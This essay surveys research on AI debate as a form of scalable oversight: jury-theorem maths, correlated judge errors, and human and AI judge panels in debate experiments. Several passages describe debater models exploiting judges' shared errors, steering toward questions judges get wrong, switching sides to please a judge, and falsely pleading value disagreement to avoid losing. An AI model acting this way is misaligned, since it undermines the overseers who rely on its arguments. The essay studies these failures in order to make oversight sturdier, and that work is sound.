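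The best-known argument that panels make fewer mistakes comes from Condorcet's work of 1785. Suppose three planners check whether a total is correct, and each is right 60% of the time whatever the others conclude. All three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. Larger panels do better still. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time, and larger panels do even worse.

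| Number of judges | Majority right, if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Under the jury theorem, a majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows if the judges are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each is more likely to be wrong, the majority's accuracy approaches zero. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mentions the theorem when it discusses whether teams could judge debates better than individuals, and notes that majority votes can also make weakly bad judgments worse.

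Adding judges to a panel raises its accuracy quickly when each judge is already good. If three judges are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time. If each judge is right only 51% of the time, the panel needs about 13,500 judges for its majority to be right 99% of the time.

Panels could be very useful for deciding leaf questions. In the example of 300 short debates about published papers, a judge who got one leaf question in a hundred wrong made an honest Alice lose at least once about 95% of the time. If three judges with the same error rate voted independently on each leaf question, she would lose at least once only about 9% of the time. But if all three always made the same mistakes, the figure would still be about 95%.

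The theorem also assumes that judges are better than chance on each question. Suppose they are right 75% of the time on seven questions out of ten and 25% of the time on the other three, which averages to 60%. A panel of 101 would get almost all the easier questions right and almost all the harder ones wrong, so it would score 70%. It would score 98% if the judges were right 60% of the time on every question.

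### How many judges is a panel worth?

Statisticians use a correlation, ρ, to measure how much judges tend to make the same mistakes. It is 0 if the judges make mistakes independently, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together.

Count each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and call the variance of a single vote σ². The average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. If every pair of judges has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

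σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

This is the variance that m independent judges would have if

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Seven judges with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 7/4, or 1.75, independent judges. Adding more judges can never raise this number above 1/ρ, which is two here.

| Judges on the panel | Worth at ρ = 0 | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
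| 7 | 7 | 4.4 | 1.75 |
| 101 | 101 | 9.2 | 1.98 |

These numbers measure how steady the panel's average vote is, and they don't translate directly into accuracy. Suppose seven judges are each right 60% of the time. On half the questions they all rely on the same source and give the same answer, and on the other half they think independently. The correlation between judges is then 0.5, and the majority is right about 66% of the time. By the formula, an enormous panel of such judges would be worth only two independent judges. But it would be right 80% of the time, because it would always be right on the questions where its members thought independently and right 60% of the time on the rest.

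Judges can make the same mistakes without communicating. In the example with seven easier questions and three harder ones, the judges answered independently but all found the same questions hard. That alone gives a correlation of about 0.22 between their mistakes, so a panel of 101 is equivalent to between four and five judges whose mistakes are uncorrelated.

A debate gives the judges on a panel another reason to make the same mistakes, because they all read the same exchange. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal debate about computer science in which a layperson misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the layperson was thinking and never cleared up the misunderstanding. Adding more judges to read that transcript would not have supplied the missing explanation. The researchers fixed the problem in their next debate by letting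 a judge ask questions along the way.

The same paper proposes a search for "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur forecasters who predicted world events better than many professionals and did better still in teams. One way to find them might be to compare each candidate's verdicts with other judges'. This method can be used when nobody knows the right answers, but it could favour people who make the same mistakes as everyone else, which would raise ρ.

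### Three small models

When AI judges make the same mistakes, a panel can be barely more accurate than a single judge. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models as judges of other models' answers in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each full test consisted of 64,824 verdicts. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. The best of the ten possible three-judge panels drawn from the top five judges was right 89.61% of the time.

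If the judges had been independent, a majority vote of even the weakest three of the five would have been right about 96% of the time. The actual gain of 0.06 percentage points is smaller than the standard error of a single score, about 0.12 points. It also comes from the best of ten panels, which the researchers could identify only after seeing the results.

The models had similar strengths and weaknesses. The best ones scored between 92% and 97% on mathematics but only between 76% and 80% on a test of everyday common sense. Laddha and colleagues also gave the top judges six different personas, such as a strict judge or a lenient one, and the judges' accuracy hardly changed. This gives little reason to expect that changing a judge's persona creates an independent judge, though it doesn't prove that the judges kept making the same mistakes.

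The judges in this experiment had the correct answer and only had to decide whether the other model's answer matched it. In scalable oversight, nobody has the correct answer, which makes judging harder. A panel might then help more, or its members might share even more of their mistakes.

### Debaters choose the questions

As UK AISI warned, trained debaters could steer toward the questions that people get wrong, and adding judges can then make the result worse. Suppose each judge is right 75% of the time on seven questions out of ten and 25% of the time on the other three. If a dishonest debater raises only the harder questions, a single judge will be right a quarter of the time. A panel of 101 will almost never be right, although it would get 70% of the full mix of questions right.

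Some evidence suggests that training pushes debaters in this direction. After their experiments with mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues concluded that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what they can do. The eight votes in those experiments all came from one model, so any weakness would probably have affected most of them. People can also make mistakes that favor the same side. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found in a study of 369 people that manipulative styles of argument shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them.

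UK AISI observes that a procedure can overcome random errors by collecting enough answers, but has to ask different questions to overcome systematic errors.

A more varied panel may make fewer mistakes. Suppose each judge is wrong on 10% of possible questions. If seven judges are wrong about the same 10%, a debater who finds one of those questions wins all seven votes. If the judges' errors are independent, a majority of the seven is wrong on only about 0.3% of questions, compared with 2.8% for a panel of three.

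Carro and colleagues report that *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries may reduce this risk. They also report its warning that if the jurors share a bias, a majority vote preserves the error and a larger jury doesn't help.

A panel whose majority is wrong on only 0.3% of questions is still wrong on a great many, and a debater who could raise any question would need only one of them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata reportedly consider the worst case crucial, meaning the worst claim that a debater could actually lead the jury to consider. Diversity makes such claims rarer and probably harder to find, but experiments with trained debaters are needed to test whether a capable debater could still find them.

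A diverse panel can also be less accurate than its best judge. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and two independent newcomers are each right 60% of the time. With one vote each, the majority is right only 79% of the time. The panel could give the expert more votes if it knew who the expert was, but on hard questions the judges' own confidence may be its only evidence of who that is.

UK AISI's 2025 research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, leaves open whether training would improve if developers pooled the answers of several raters, gave more weight to confident answers, or let raters discuss a question before answering. Developers could weight each answer by the rater's confidence, or adjust the weight of all of a rater's answers if that person's confidence has been a poor guide in the past. The agenda doesn't argue for diverse juries. It also assumes that people could in principle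 know the quality of the AI's output, so it doesn't cover disputes like the one about the care homes.

Some panels have the simpler problem of one faulty judge. Suppose five judges estimate the cost of a repair. Four give estimates of €70, €72, €74 and €76, but the fifth, a model that has broken down, gives €7,000. The average is about €1,458, while the median is €74. *RoPoLL*, a 2026 paper on panels of AI judges, proves that a single corrupted judge can bias an ordinary average without limit, and proposes a way of combining scores that tolerates corruption in up to half the panel. That method wouldn't help against an argument that misleads most of the judges.

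### What 507 people did

The experiment by Carro and colleagues is the main evidence on panels of human judges in debate. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements, ten for each of ten topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. One statement in each pair was true. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

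The human judges were 507 people recruited online. Before reading anything, each chose between two general statements about a topic, such as whether humans had ever developed reliable supersonic aircraft. This separated people who started with a true belief from those who started with a false one, much as Rahman and colleagues had done in 2025. The researchers kept the two groups roughly equal in size, removing some responses at random where necessary. Each person then picked one of the two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read the debate and answered again.

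| How people judged | What the percentages count | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | the same 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

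Another 80 people heard from a single AI that argued for one statement, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. A further 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a related claim, and 58.4% of them were right. The groups add up to 493 people, slightly fewer than the stated total.

After the experiment, the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and worked out what each group's majority vote would have been. The figures in those two rows are percentages of groups, and the others are percentages of individuals. With a simple majority, the number of groups that were right rose from 31 to 45. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 33 to 47, two more in each case.

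The improvement from before to after the debate was statistically significant for people judging alone and for both kinds of voting, but not for either discussion condition. In the table, groups of three did only five to eight percentage points better than individuals after the debate, and with so few groups and individuals, chance could easily produce that difference.

The jury theorem makes a small difference plausible. The voting groups came from three conditions with 324 people in all, about 59% of whom were right after the debate. If people with that accuracy voted independently in groups of three, the majority would be right about 63% of the time, close to the 62.5% the researchers found. The margin of error on the 62.5% is about eleven points either way, so the match may be luck.

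Debate's effect on individual judges may matter more. Those who judged alone were right less than half the time before the debate and more than half the time after it. If their judgments were independent and every question were equally hard for them, a panel of 101 would have been right about 4% of the time without the debate and about 94% of the time with it. Under those assumptions, a panel should vote after debate has made its members right more than half the time, because in an earlier vote the panel would be wrong more often than its members are individually.

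But the average combines two kinds of judge with very different results. Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% for those with a true general belief. Those with a false one improved much more, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but were still wrong more often than right. Among the voting groups, 83.3% were right after the debate when most members had started with a true belief, compared with 41.7% when most had started with a false one.

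The overall result therefore depends on the even split that the researchers arranged. If 80% of a population started with the false belief and the accuracy of each kind of judge stayed the same, a randomly chosen judge would be right just under half the time even after a debate. A larger panel would then do slightly worse. Developers who wanted to use a jury would need to know how common the relevant false beliefs are among its potential members.

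### Confidence and discussion

Among people who had read a debate, the more confident were right more often. About 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who gave a confidence of at least 75, so weighting votes by confidence could help.

Confidence wasn't a reliable guide to accuracy in general, however. Among people who heard from only one AI, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly. If a panel gives more weight to confident members, a debater gains by making the mistaken ones more confident.

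Discussion also raised confidence without improving accuracy. In the human groups, two to four people talked online for three to ten minutes with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, while their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. UK AISI had good reason to ask about discussion, since earlier research found that it could greatly improve a crowd's estimates. Carro and colleagues may have missed a modest benefit because their sample was small.

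### Panels that start with a false belief

Carro and colleagues also ran more than 40 experiments with AI judges. Models usually had prior knowledge of the facts, so they instructed each judge to take a true or a false view of the general topic. Most panels were copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The diverse panels mixed five models from three companies, and the instructions gave each judge a different background.

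| Panel | What the percentages count | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies, majority vote | panels | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
| 7 copies, majority vote | panels | 52.5% | 56.3% | |
| 3 copies, weighted vote | panels | 52.5% | 55.3% | |
| 7 copies, weighted vote | panels | 63.1% | 62.1% | |
| 3 copies, had to agree | panels | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
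| 3 copies, free to disagree | judges | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 7 copies, free to disagree | judges | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 3 diverse models, free to disagree | judges | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| 7 diverse models, free to disagree | judges | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

None of these panels improved significantly from the debate itself. Panels that had to reach a consensus did worst, losing about five points during the discussion. The scoring could account for most of that loss, because the researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, and about 4% of panels failed to agree.

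Discussion significantly helped only the diverse panels of seven, which rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. They had lost three points during the debate, so they ended only three points above where they had started. The diverse panels of three also improved, but that gain could be due to chance.

How judges changed their minds suggests why diversity helped. In panels of three copies of the same judge, those outvoted after the debate switched sides 25% of the time during a free discussion, while those in the majority switched 8% of the time. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Copies tended to follow the majority whether or not it was right. In diverse panels of seven, outvoted judges with the wrong answer switched 28% of the time, compared with 11% for those with the right answer, so discussion tended to move outvoted judges towards the right answer.

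Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three, but the experiment's design left little room for the improvement the jury theorem predicts. The researchers gave most of the judges a true belief in half the panels and a false one in the other half. The majority was always as narrow as possible, at two to one or four to three. Since the judges mostly stuck to the belief they had received, the panels' votes were right close to 50% of the time, whatever the panel's size. With simple voting in panels of three, 95% of the panels with a true majority were right, compared with 12% of those with a false majority. The result shows that extra judges don't help when most of the panel shares an error, but leaves open whether they help when the judges' errors differ.

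Weighting votes by confidence was also riskier with these models. When a judge had received a false belief, it was usually less confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, so a weighted vote could favour a wrong answer.

### What the experiment leaves open

Carro and colleagues call their results for panels preliminary. Their diverse panels varied both the models and the backgrounds, so it is unclear which of the two helped. They tried only two sizes of AI panel, and they didn't test voting with diverse panels, although the jury theorem gives the strongest reason to try that arrangement.

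The researchers assigned the statements that the debaters argued for, and the debaters weren't trained to win debates before these judges, so they couldn't search for claims that most of the panel would get wrong. The experiment therefore measures how panels perform on a fixed set of questions. It doesn't test the harder case, in which debaters choose what to argue.

The answers counted as right need some care too, because the researchers took the true statements from reliable sources but had no subject experts check them. For example, they counted as true the general belief that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". A person who takes "organ" to mean a complete one that a surgeon could transplant might reasonably disagree, and the researchers would then put that person in the group with false beliefs for reading a word differently. This problem affected how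 they sorted people more than how they scored them, and most of the other topics are less open to different readings.

### Unanimous after one round

Discussion that makes judges agree without making them more accurate can also hide the cases that need checking. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from seven providers to judge whether 600 pieces of code were correct, and ran a full set of tests on the code to check their answers. The judges first voted alone. In each of three more rounds, every judge saw the other six verdicts with short extracts from the reasoning behind them, then voted again. This was a discussion among the judges, with no debaters trying to win their votes, though Shu calls it debate.

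To make fair comparisons, Shu followed the 291 pieces of code on which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round. The panel was unanimous on 39.5% of them at first, 95.2% after one round of discussion and 99.3% by the third round. The majority's accuracy rose only slightly, from 91.8% to 92.4%. Of the judges who changed their vote in the first round, 96% moved toward the majority they had just seen.

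The panel originally made 24 mistakes, and at least one judge voted the other way on 16 of them. After three rounds it made 22 mistakes, all of them unanimous.

Shu repeated the first round with less information to see what caused the agreement. The comparison uses 280 pieces of code that had readable verdicts in every condition.

| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
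| Nothing yet (original vote) | 43% |
| No other opinions, only a request to look again carefully | 84% |
| Random verdicts with stock explanations | 78% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | about 90% |
| Real verdicts and extracts from the reasoning | about 94% |

Most of the agreement appeared when the judges looked again without any contact with one another. Seeing the real verdicts added about six percentage points, and seeing some of the reasons added another four. When the judges saw random verdicts instead, about 90% of their changes went toward the random majority. So the models agreed mainly because they reacted alike to a second request, and only slightly because they had read one another's arguments. Shu cites Guneet Kohli's 2026 study, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. By the formula above, nine judges are equivalent to two independent judges if their correlation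 is about 0.44.

The 291 pieces of code were easier than average. Shu had to drop the rest because at least one judge, usually the same one, gave an unreadable reply, and the dropped cases were much more likely to have had a close vote. The panel reached agreement just as quickly without that judge, and a smaller test with mathematics problems gave a similar result, but these results don't show what would have happened in the most contested cases.

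The disagreement lost in discussion was mainly useful when the vote was close. Two thirds of the original mistakes had a split vote, but so did about 60% of all 291 pieces, so a split alone was a weak sign of error. Across all 600 pieces, the original majority was wrong 35% of the time when the vote was four to three and 15% of the time otherwise. A developer with limited expert time could have sent the four-to-three cases to a person, but after two rounds of discussion, none of the 291 pieces had a vote that close.

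Shu also tried adding a different kind of evidence by replacing one judge's vote with the result of running the code on a fifth of its tests. Shu did this for each of the seven judges on all 291 pieces of code, for a total of 2,037 replacements. Before the discussion, eight replacements changed the panel's decision, and all eight corrected a mistake. They concerned only two pieces of code, so the benefit was small. After the discussion, no replacement changed a decision, because one vote can't overturn a majority of six. A human expert with one vote on such a panel would have the same difficulty.

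Laddha and colleagues also let their panels of small models criticize one another's verdicts for up to five rounds, and accuracy fell in every version they tried. This and the results for copies of Claude make a good case for recording each judge's vote before any discussion. Developers could then use close votes to decide which questions to send to an expert. The expert may find that some judges made a mistake, or that all of them had the facts right but applied different standards.

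## What can be done when the judges disagree about values?

Adding judges or improving the voting rule can't remove a difference in standards. But people sometimes change their minds about what matters after hearing a good argument, so two camps of judges might move closer together if they heard the same debate.

### Two camps, the same arguments

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tried something close to this with COVID-19. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people whose views matched the scientific consensus and 34 skeptics. The participants judged whether 121 claims were true, for example that home-made cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles.

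In each of 448 debate sessions, one copy of GPT-4o argued for "true" and another for "false" over three rounds. Both cited sources, and the judge could question either one. The researchers compared these with 448 sessions of "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argued for one answer. That answer was right about half the time.

| Judges | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy |
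|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2%, then 70.1% | 61.4%, then 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2%, then 71.1% | 63.4%, then 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0%, then 69.0% | 59.3%, then 64.3% |

Judges who heard a debate ended ten points ahead of those who heard one adviser. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and puts the lead at 4 to 10%. On COVID-19, debate's lead was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptics, though the skeptics' result could be due to chance. Both groups gained about seven points from debate, and its lead was larger among mainstream judges mainly because the single adviser made them worse.

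The gap in accuracy between mainstream judges and skeptics was 2.2 points before the debates and 2.1 points after. There was little gap to close, since the skeptics judged specific claims almost as well as the mainstream judges did. Equal accuracy also isn't the same as agreement, because two groups can be right equally often about different claims. If everyone's mistakes were independent, a mainstream judge and a skeptic would have given the same answer about 53% of the time before a debate and 58% after. This small increase in agreement would come entirely from both groups being right more often.

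In the experiment with 507 people, where false beliefs made much more difference, debate narrowed the gap between the two kinds of judge from about 42 points to 26. With AI judges, debate can widen the gap. When Carro and colleagues put three copies of one model on a panel, the same debate arguments raised the accuracy of judges assigned a true belief from 91.2% to 97.1% and lowered that of judges assigned a false one from 10.9% to 3.9%.

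All these claims were about facts, though. Somebody who thinks cloth masks work better than surgical ones is mistaken, and a debater can point to the evidence. Whether a town should require masks is partly a question of values.

### Questions without a right answer

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on 145 subjective questions from collections of moral dilemmas and of opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models debated one another in every pairing. A fifth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates, with instructions to be objective.

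When both debaters spoke at once, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, with different debaters and the arguments in different orders. It chose the same side 84.5% of the time, so changing the arguments seldom changed the verdict. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced its verdicts. Some questions may also have been one-sided, since the collections included dilemmas with little ambiguity. The experiment used only one AI judge, so it can't show whether two judges with different values would have come to agree.

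Where the debate did make a difference, the reasons weren't reassuring. One model, o3, won more than 70% of its simultaneous debates, although every debater argued both sides of each question. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. All four models were also more persuasive when they argued for the position they already held. That last result is encouraging for factual questions, because it suggests that honest debaters have an advantage, but it means that a developer who asks for a verdict on a moral question may partly be finding out what the debaters prefer.

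Before some debates, the researchers also let the debating models choose a side after reading a description of a judge with opposing values, and the models often switched to the side that the judge would presumably like. Switching makes sense because a debater wins by predicting the judge, but it doesn't give the judge much reason to reconsider.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that one can easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs in pictures and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They suggest picking a subject on which people's unaided answers show a bias and measuring whether longer debates reduce it. That would be a useful test for biases, because researchers can say which direction counts as improvement, but nobody can say that for the brother and sister choosing a care home.

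### With unlimited time to think

A debate lasts minutes, so it is unlikely to change what people care about. A bolder hope concerns what they would think without their ordinary limits. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, takes this as its ideal and calls it reflective equilibrium. The philosopher John Rawls used the term for the point at which a person's principles and judgments about particular cases fit together, after the person has adjusted each in light of the other.

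People in this state would plausibly agree much more than they do now. Many disputes that seem to be about values are partly about facts. Two neighbours who quarrel over a speed limit may both want fewer deaths and disagree only about whether a lower limit would prevent any. Other disputes come from biases, such as favouring one's own group, which many people would disown if they noticed them. Anyone who thinks long enough about a principle will also find cases where it gives an answer they can't accept. With unlimited time, everyone would find the same cases, which might push their views in the same direction.

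Irving and Askell expect disagreement to persist even then, and they point out that the correct answer can depend on the community. In a trust game, an investor gives money to a second player, who decides how much to return. Returning at least half may be right in one community but not in another. Perfect knowledge wouldn't remove that difference, because both communities may already understand the game perfectly.

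They also doubt whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. They cite the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human is a perfectly rational being inside "an error-prone psychological shell". If Sugden is right, removing a person's errors doesn't reveal a finished set of preferences. The values a person ends up with might depend on which arguments they heard first. If one person could reach different values depending on that order, there is little reason to expect two people to agree.

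No experiment can settle whether people would converge if they had unlimited time to reflect, because nobody has unlimited time. UK AISI's research agenda leaves open even the smaller question of whether giving raters more time to reflect helps or hurts training. A developer therefore can't base a training process on the hope that people would converge.

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) names five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgment, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, lack of expertise, and "plural and contested values". A judge who overcame the first four would still face the problem of contested values.

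The tram planners are in this position. Suppose the city can now choose between a version of the tram that is cheaper to run and a bus lane. The tram costs €1,000 million to build and €20 million a year to run, and brings benefits worth €50 million a year. The bus lane costs €50 million to build and €5 million a year to run, and brings benefits worth €15 million a year.

| Option | Net benefit over 10 years (€ million) | Net benefit over 60 years (€ million) |
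|---|---|---|
| Tram | −700 | 800 |
| Bus lane | 50 | 550 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Everyone accepts these figures. The planners who count over 60 years want the tram, and those who count over ten want the bus lane.

### Asking what people would accept

The city could instead ask a factual question, such as what share of residents would accept the tram after hearing the case for and against it. A planner who loves the tram and one who hates it could both work out that the answer is about 62%, and the city could check by putting both cases to a random sample. The judge's own opinion of the tram would no longer matter, and the debaters would be arguing about a question with a definite answer. Debate before randomly drawn raters already relies on forecasts of this kind.

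The question needs careful wording. Irving and Askell note that in the trust game, a researcher could learn the local standard by asking earlier players how much the second player should return, but not by asking how much most players do return. Both are factual questions about the same people, but only answers to the first show what they think is right.

The city gives up any claim that the residents are right. A forecast that 62% of them would accept a route can be correct even if the route ruins a dozen shopkeepers. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes the normative problem of deciding what the target should be from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want and what effects actions will have. A forecast helps only with the epistemic problem. The city still has to decide what level of acceptance is enough, and whether commuters from outside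 or people not yet born should count.

A more basic problem is that there may be no fixed share to forecast, because the answer depends on how residents hear the case. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) starts from earlier findings that people don't always judge humans and AI systems alike, so residents might react differently if they knew that an AI had drawn up the plan. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues for a 2026 workshop, adds that irrelevant alternatives can shift people's preferences between two options. If the debaters present the two cases themselves, they also influence the share they are forecasting. Suppose 58% would accept the tram if its supporter spoke last, but only 46% if its opponent did. With a threshold of one half, the order of speaking would determine whether the tram was approved.

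The city can answer this by fixing the form of the hearing in advance, including its length, who writes the material and what residents learn about the AI's role. If a coin toss decides who speaks last, the expected share is 52%, and neither debater can change that by arguing about the order. Fixing the form makes the forecast well defined, but it doesn't make this hearing fairer than another. The city could run a second version and compare the results. If a change in presentation moves the result by twelve points, the city should say that 52% is hardly a mandate.

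This works best as evidence for whoever has to decide. It seems much weaker as a replacement for deciding, because the result depends so heavily on the threshold and on whose views count.

### Answering that it depends

A debater can win without defending either the tram or the bus lane by showing that there is no confident answer, as with the plea that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Irving and colleagues also illustrate this with a long board game. Alice says that nobody can settle who wins within 100 moves. She and Bob then play 100 moves, with Bob trying to win and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins in time, he has refuted her. So an opponent can sometimes test a plea of ignorance like any other claim.

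A claim that the answer depends on values could work in a similar way. Bob says that the choice depends on how many years one counts, and names the two periods. Alice can defeat him by showing that both periods favour the same option, or that no informed person would use one of them. The judge only has to work out what follows from each period, which takes simple arithmetic here, and doesn't have to say which period is right.

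If the plea succeeds, Irving and Askell would have the AI choose an action that is reasonable regardless of the disagreement, or return the question to people for more deliberation. Debate could help to find such an action. Alice names an action a, and Bob tries to name an outlook v from which it is unacceptable. Let A(a, v) be 1 if somebody with that outlook would accept the action, and 0 otherwise. Alice can force a win if

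∃a ∀v A(a, v) = 1,

which has the same form as the two-turn debate under Theorem 1. In the tram example she would name the bus lane, because it beats doing nothing over both periods.

Nobody has to give up their standard, and the system doesn't present a contested answer as settled. But the planners who count over 60 years get a bus lane worth €550 million to them when they could have had a tram worth €800 million. Any outlook on the list can also be grounds for ruling out an action, so a long list may leave no option except waiting, much as a panel that needs near-unanimity gets stuck. Including one resident who objects to all public spending would block the bus lane. Somebody therefore has to decide which outlooks are reasonable enough to include, and people may disagree about that too.

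### Is waiting neutral?

Irving and Askell concede that admitting uncertainty isn't always enough. If a car's brakes fail, for example, the driver has to quickly dodge left or right. For long-term safety, though, they believe a safe fallback usually exists, which is to do nothing. This may not be the best choice, but they hope it is safe, and it matches what would have happened without a powerful AI system.

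Even if waiting is safe, it isn't neutral. While the city discusses the tram, the planners who oppose it get what they want, so they have little reason to end the discussion. The planners who want the tram lose €30 million in net benefits for every year it could have been running. The father who needs a care home is even worse off, since he has no nursing while his children deliberate. And waiting leaves things as they would be without powerful AI only while no one else is using it. If a rival city or company acts on its own system's advice, the situation changes anyway.

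The best reply is that only some decisions can be undone. The city can build next year what it doesn't build now, but somebody who releases a new gene into an ecosystem can't take it back. When one side fears a permanent loss and the other fears only a delay, favouring delay is defensible, though not neutral. Irving and Askell have this sort of case in mind when they write about decisions that might be catastrophic. The argument is much weaker for ordinary policy and fails in an emergency.

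### A losing debater's way out

If a plea of disagreement can win, a debater who is losing for ordinary reasons has an incentive to try one. But a successful plea has to count as a win. If the developer treated it as a draw, Alice would do no worse by opening with "tram" and waiting for Bob to correct her, and her opening answer is all that users see after training.

Suppose a debater gains one point for winning and loses one for losing. Bob has made an error in his cost figures and is about to lose, but he can claim that the dispute is really about values. If the judge accepts the claim, he gains a point as if he had won. If a rejected claim loses him only the one point he was going to lose anyway, he may as well try. If it loses him three points, he gains by trying only when the judge accepts false claims more than half the time. But an honest debater faces the same penalty. If the judge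 recognizes real disagreements about values only 40% of the time, an honest claim loses 1.4 points on average, which is worse than losing the debate. The penalty works only if the judge is fairly good at telling honest claims from false ones.

Making Bob name two outlooks should help. If he is losing because his cost figures are wrong, Alice can correct them and ask which option each outlook then favours. If both favour the same one, his plea that the choice depends on values fails. This is easy in the tram example but much harder where facts and values are hard to separate, as when two experts disagree about how relevant an experiment is.

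Irving and colleagues see the same tension in pleas of ignorance generally. Debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. A developer would notice if debaters constantly pleaded ignorance. It is harder to detect debaters claiming to know more than they do. If Bob can't win by saying that Alice should have admitted ignorance, the developer may not find out that she should have. Both errors seem likely at first, and only experiments could show whether training reduces them.

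### One verdict for each outlook

The developer could also report a separate answer for each standard. Suppose one judge assesses the options over 60 years and another over ten. Each hears a separate debate, and the system reports that the tram is better by the 60-year standard and the bus lane by the ten-year standard. Each judge has a settled standard, so each debate has a right answer in the sense of Theorem 1. This keeps minority views from being outvoted, but it requires a separate debate for every outlook.

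Some evidence from courts suggests that people can be consistent individually and still far apart. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that rules made of a few simple conditions, fitted to each judge separately, failed to explain between 2% and 33% of cases, depending on the judge. But a model trained on one judge's decisions predicted that judge much better than it predicted another, and two of the judges disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. A blend of those two judges' views would describe neither judge, while two separate verdicts would at least show how much depended on who was deciding.

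There are too many outlooks for a short list. If people divide independently on ten yes-or-no questions about values, there are 1,024 possible combinations of answers. Broad labels are too crude to represent these combinations. In the COVID-19 study, for example, mainstream and skeptical judges scored within about two points of each other on specific claims.

Imitating particular people is also hard for AI judges. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges personas based on their participants' age, gender, education, politics, type of neighbourhood and beliefs about COVID-19. After a debate, judges with personas gave the same verdict as the participant 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for judges without them. For skeptics, adding the persona lowered agreement from 70.4% to 64.8%. The judges with personas were also right up to 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the participants. This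 helps if the aim is accuracy, but describing a person was not enough to reproduce that person's verdicts.

A developer could do better by training each imitation on the verdicts of real people, and could keep the list short by reporting only outlooks that change the answer. Bob would have to name one. If he can't, a single verdict is enough. In the tram example, he needs only two of the 1,024.

Each camp might also end up with its own facts. A system shouldn't report that vaccines work by one standard and fail by another. Debaters who know which camp is judging may encourage this, since the models in the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues tended to choose the side their judge would like. Settling the facts in one debate, and separating the outlooks only afterwards, would avoid the problem. Rahman and colleagues' results give this some support, because debate helped mainstream and skeptical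 judges about equally. Their AI judges also did about as well when the debaters knew the persona (78.5%) as when they didn't (77.3%). But the debaters in that study had sources to cite, which debaters wouldn't have on a question like how many years to count.

Giving several verdicts works well when a person wants advice, such as a traveller who can pick the one that suits them. It is less useful when a city is deciding whether to build a tram, because the city has to make a single choice.

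### A panel that decides

When one action has to bind everybody, the city could choose a panel of residents by lot to hear the debate, question experts, talk it over and vote. Suppose they settle on 30 years. Over that period the tram falls €100 million short and the bus lane comes out €250 million ahead, so the city builds the bus lane. Thirty years is the city's standard because the panel chose it, just as a speed limit is the limit because a legislature set it, and no one has to believe it was the true answer all along.

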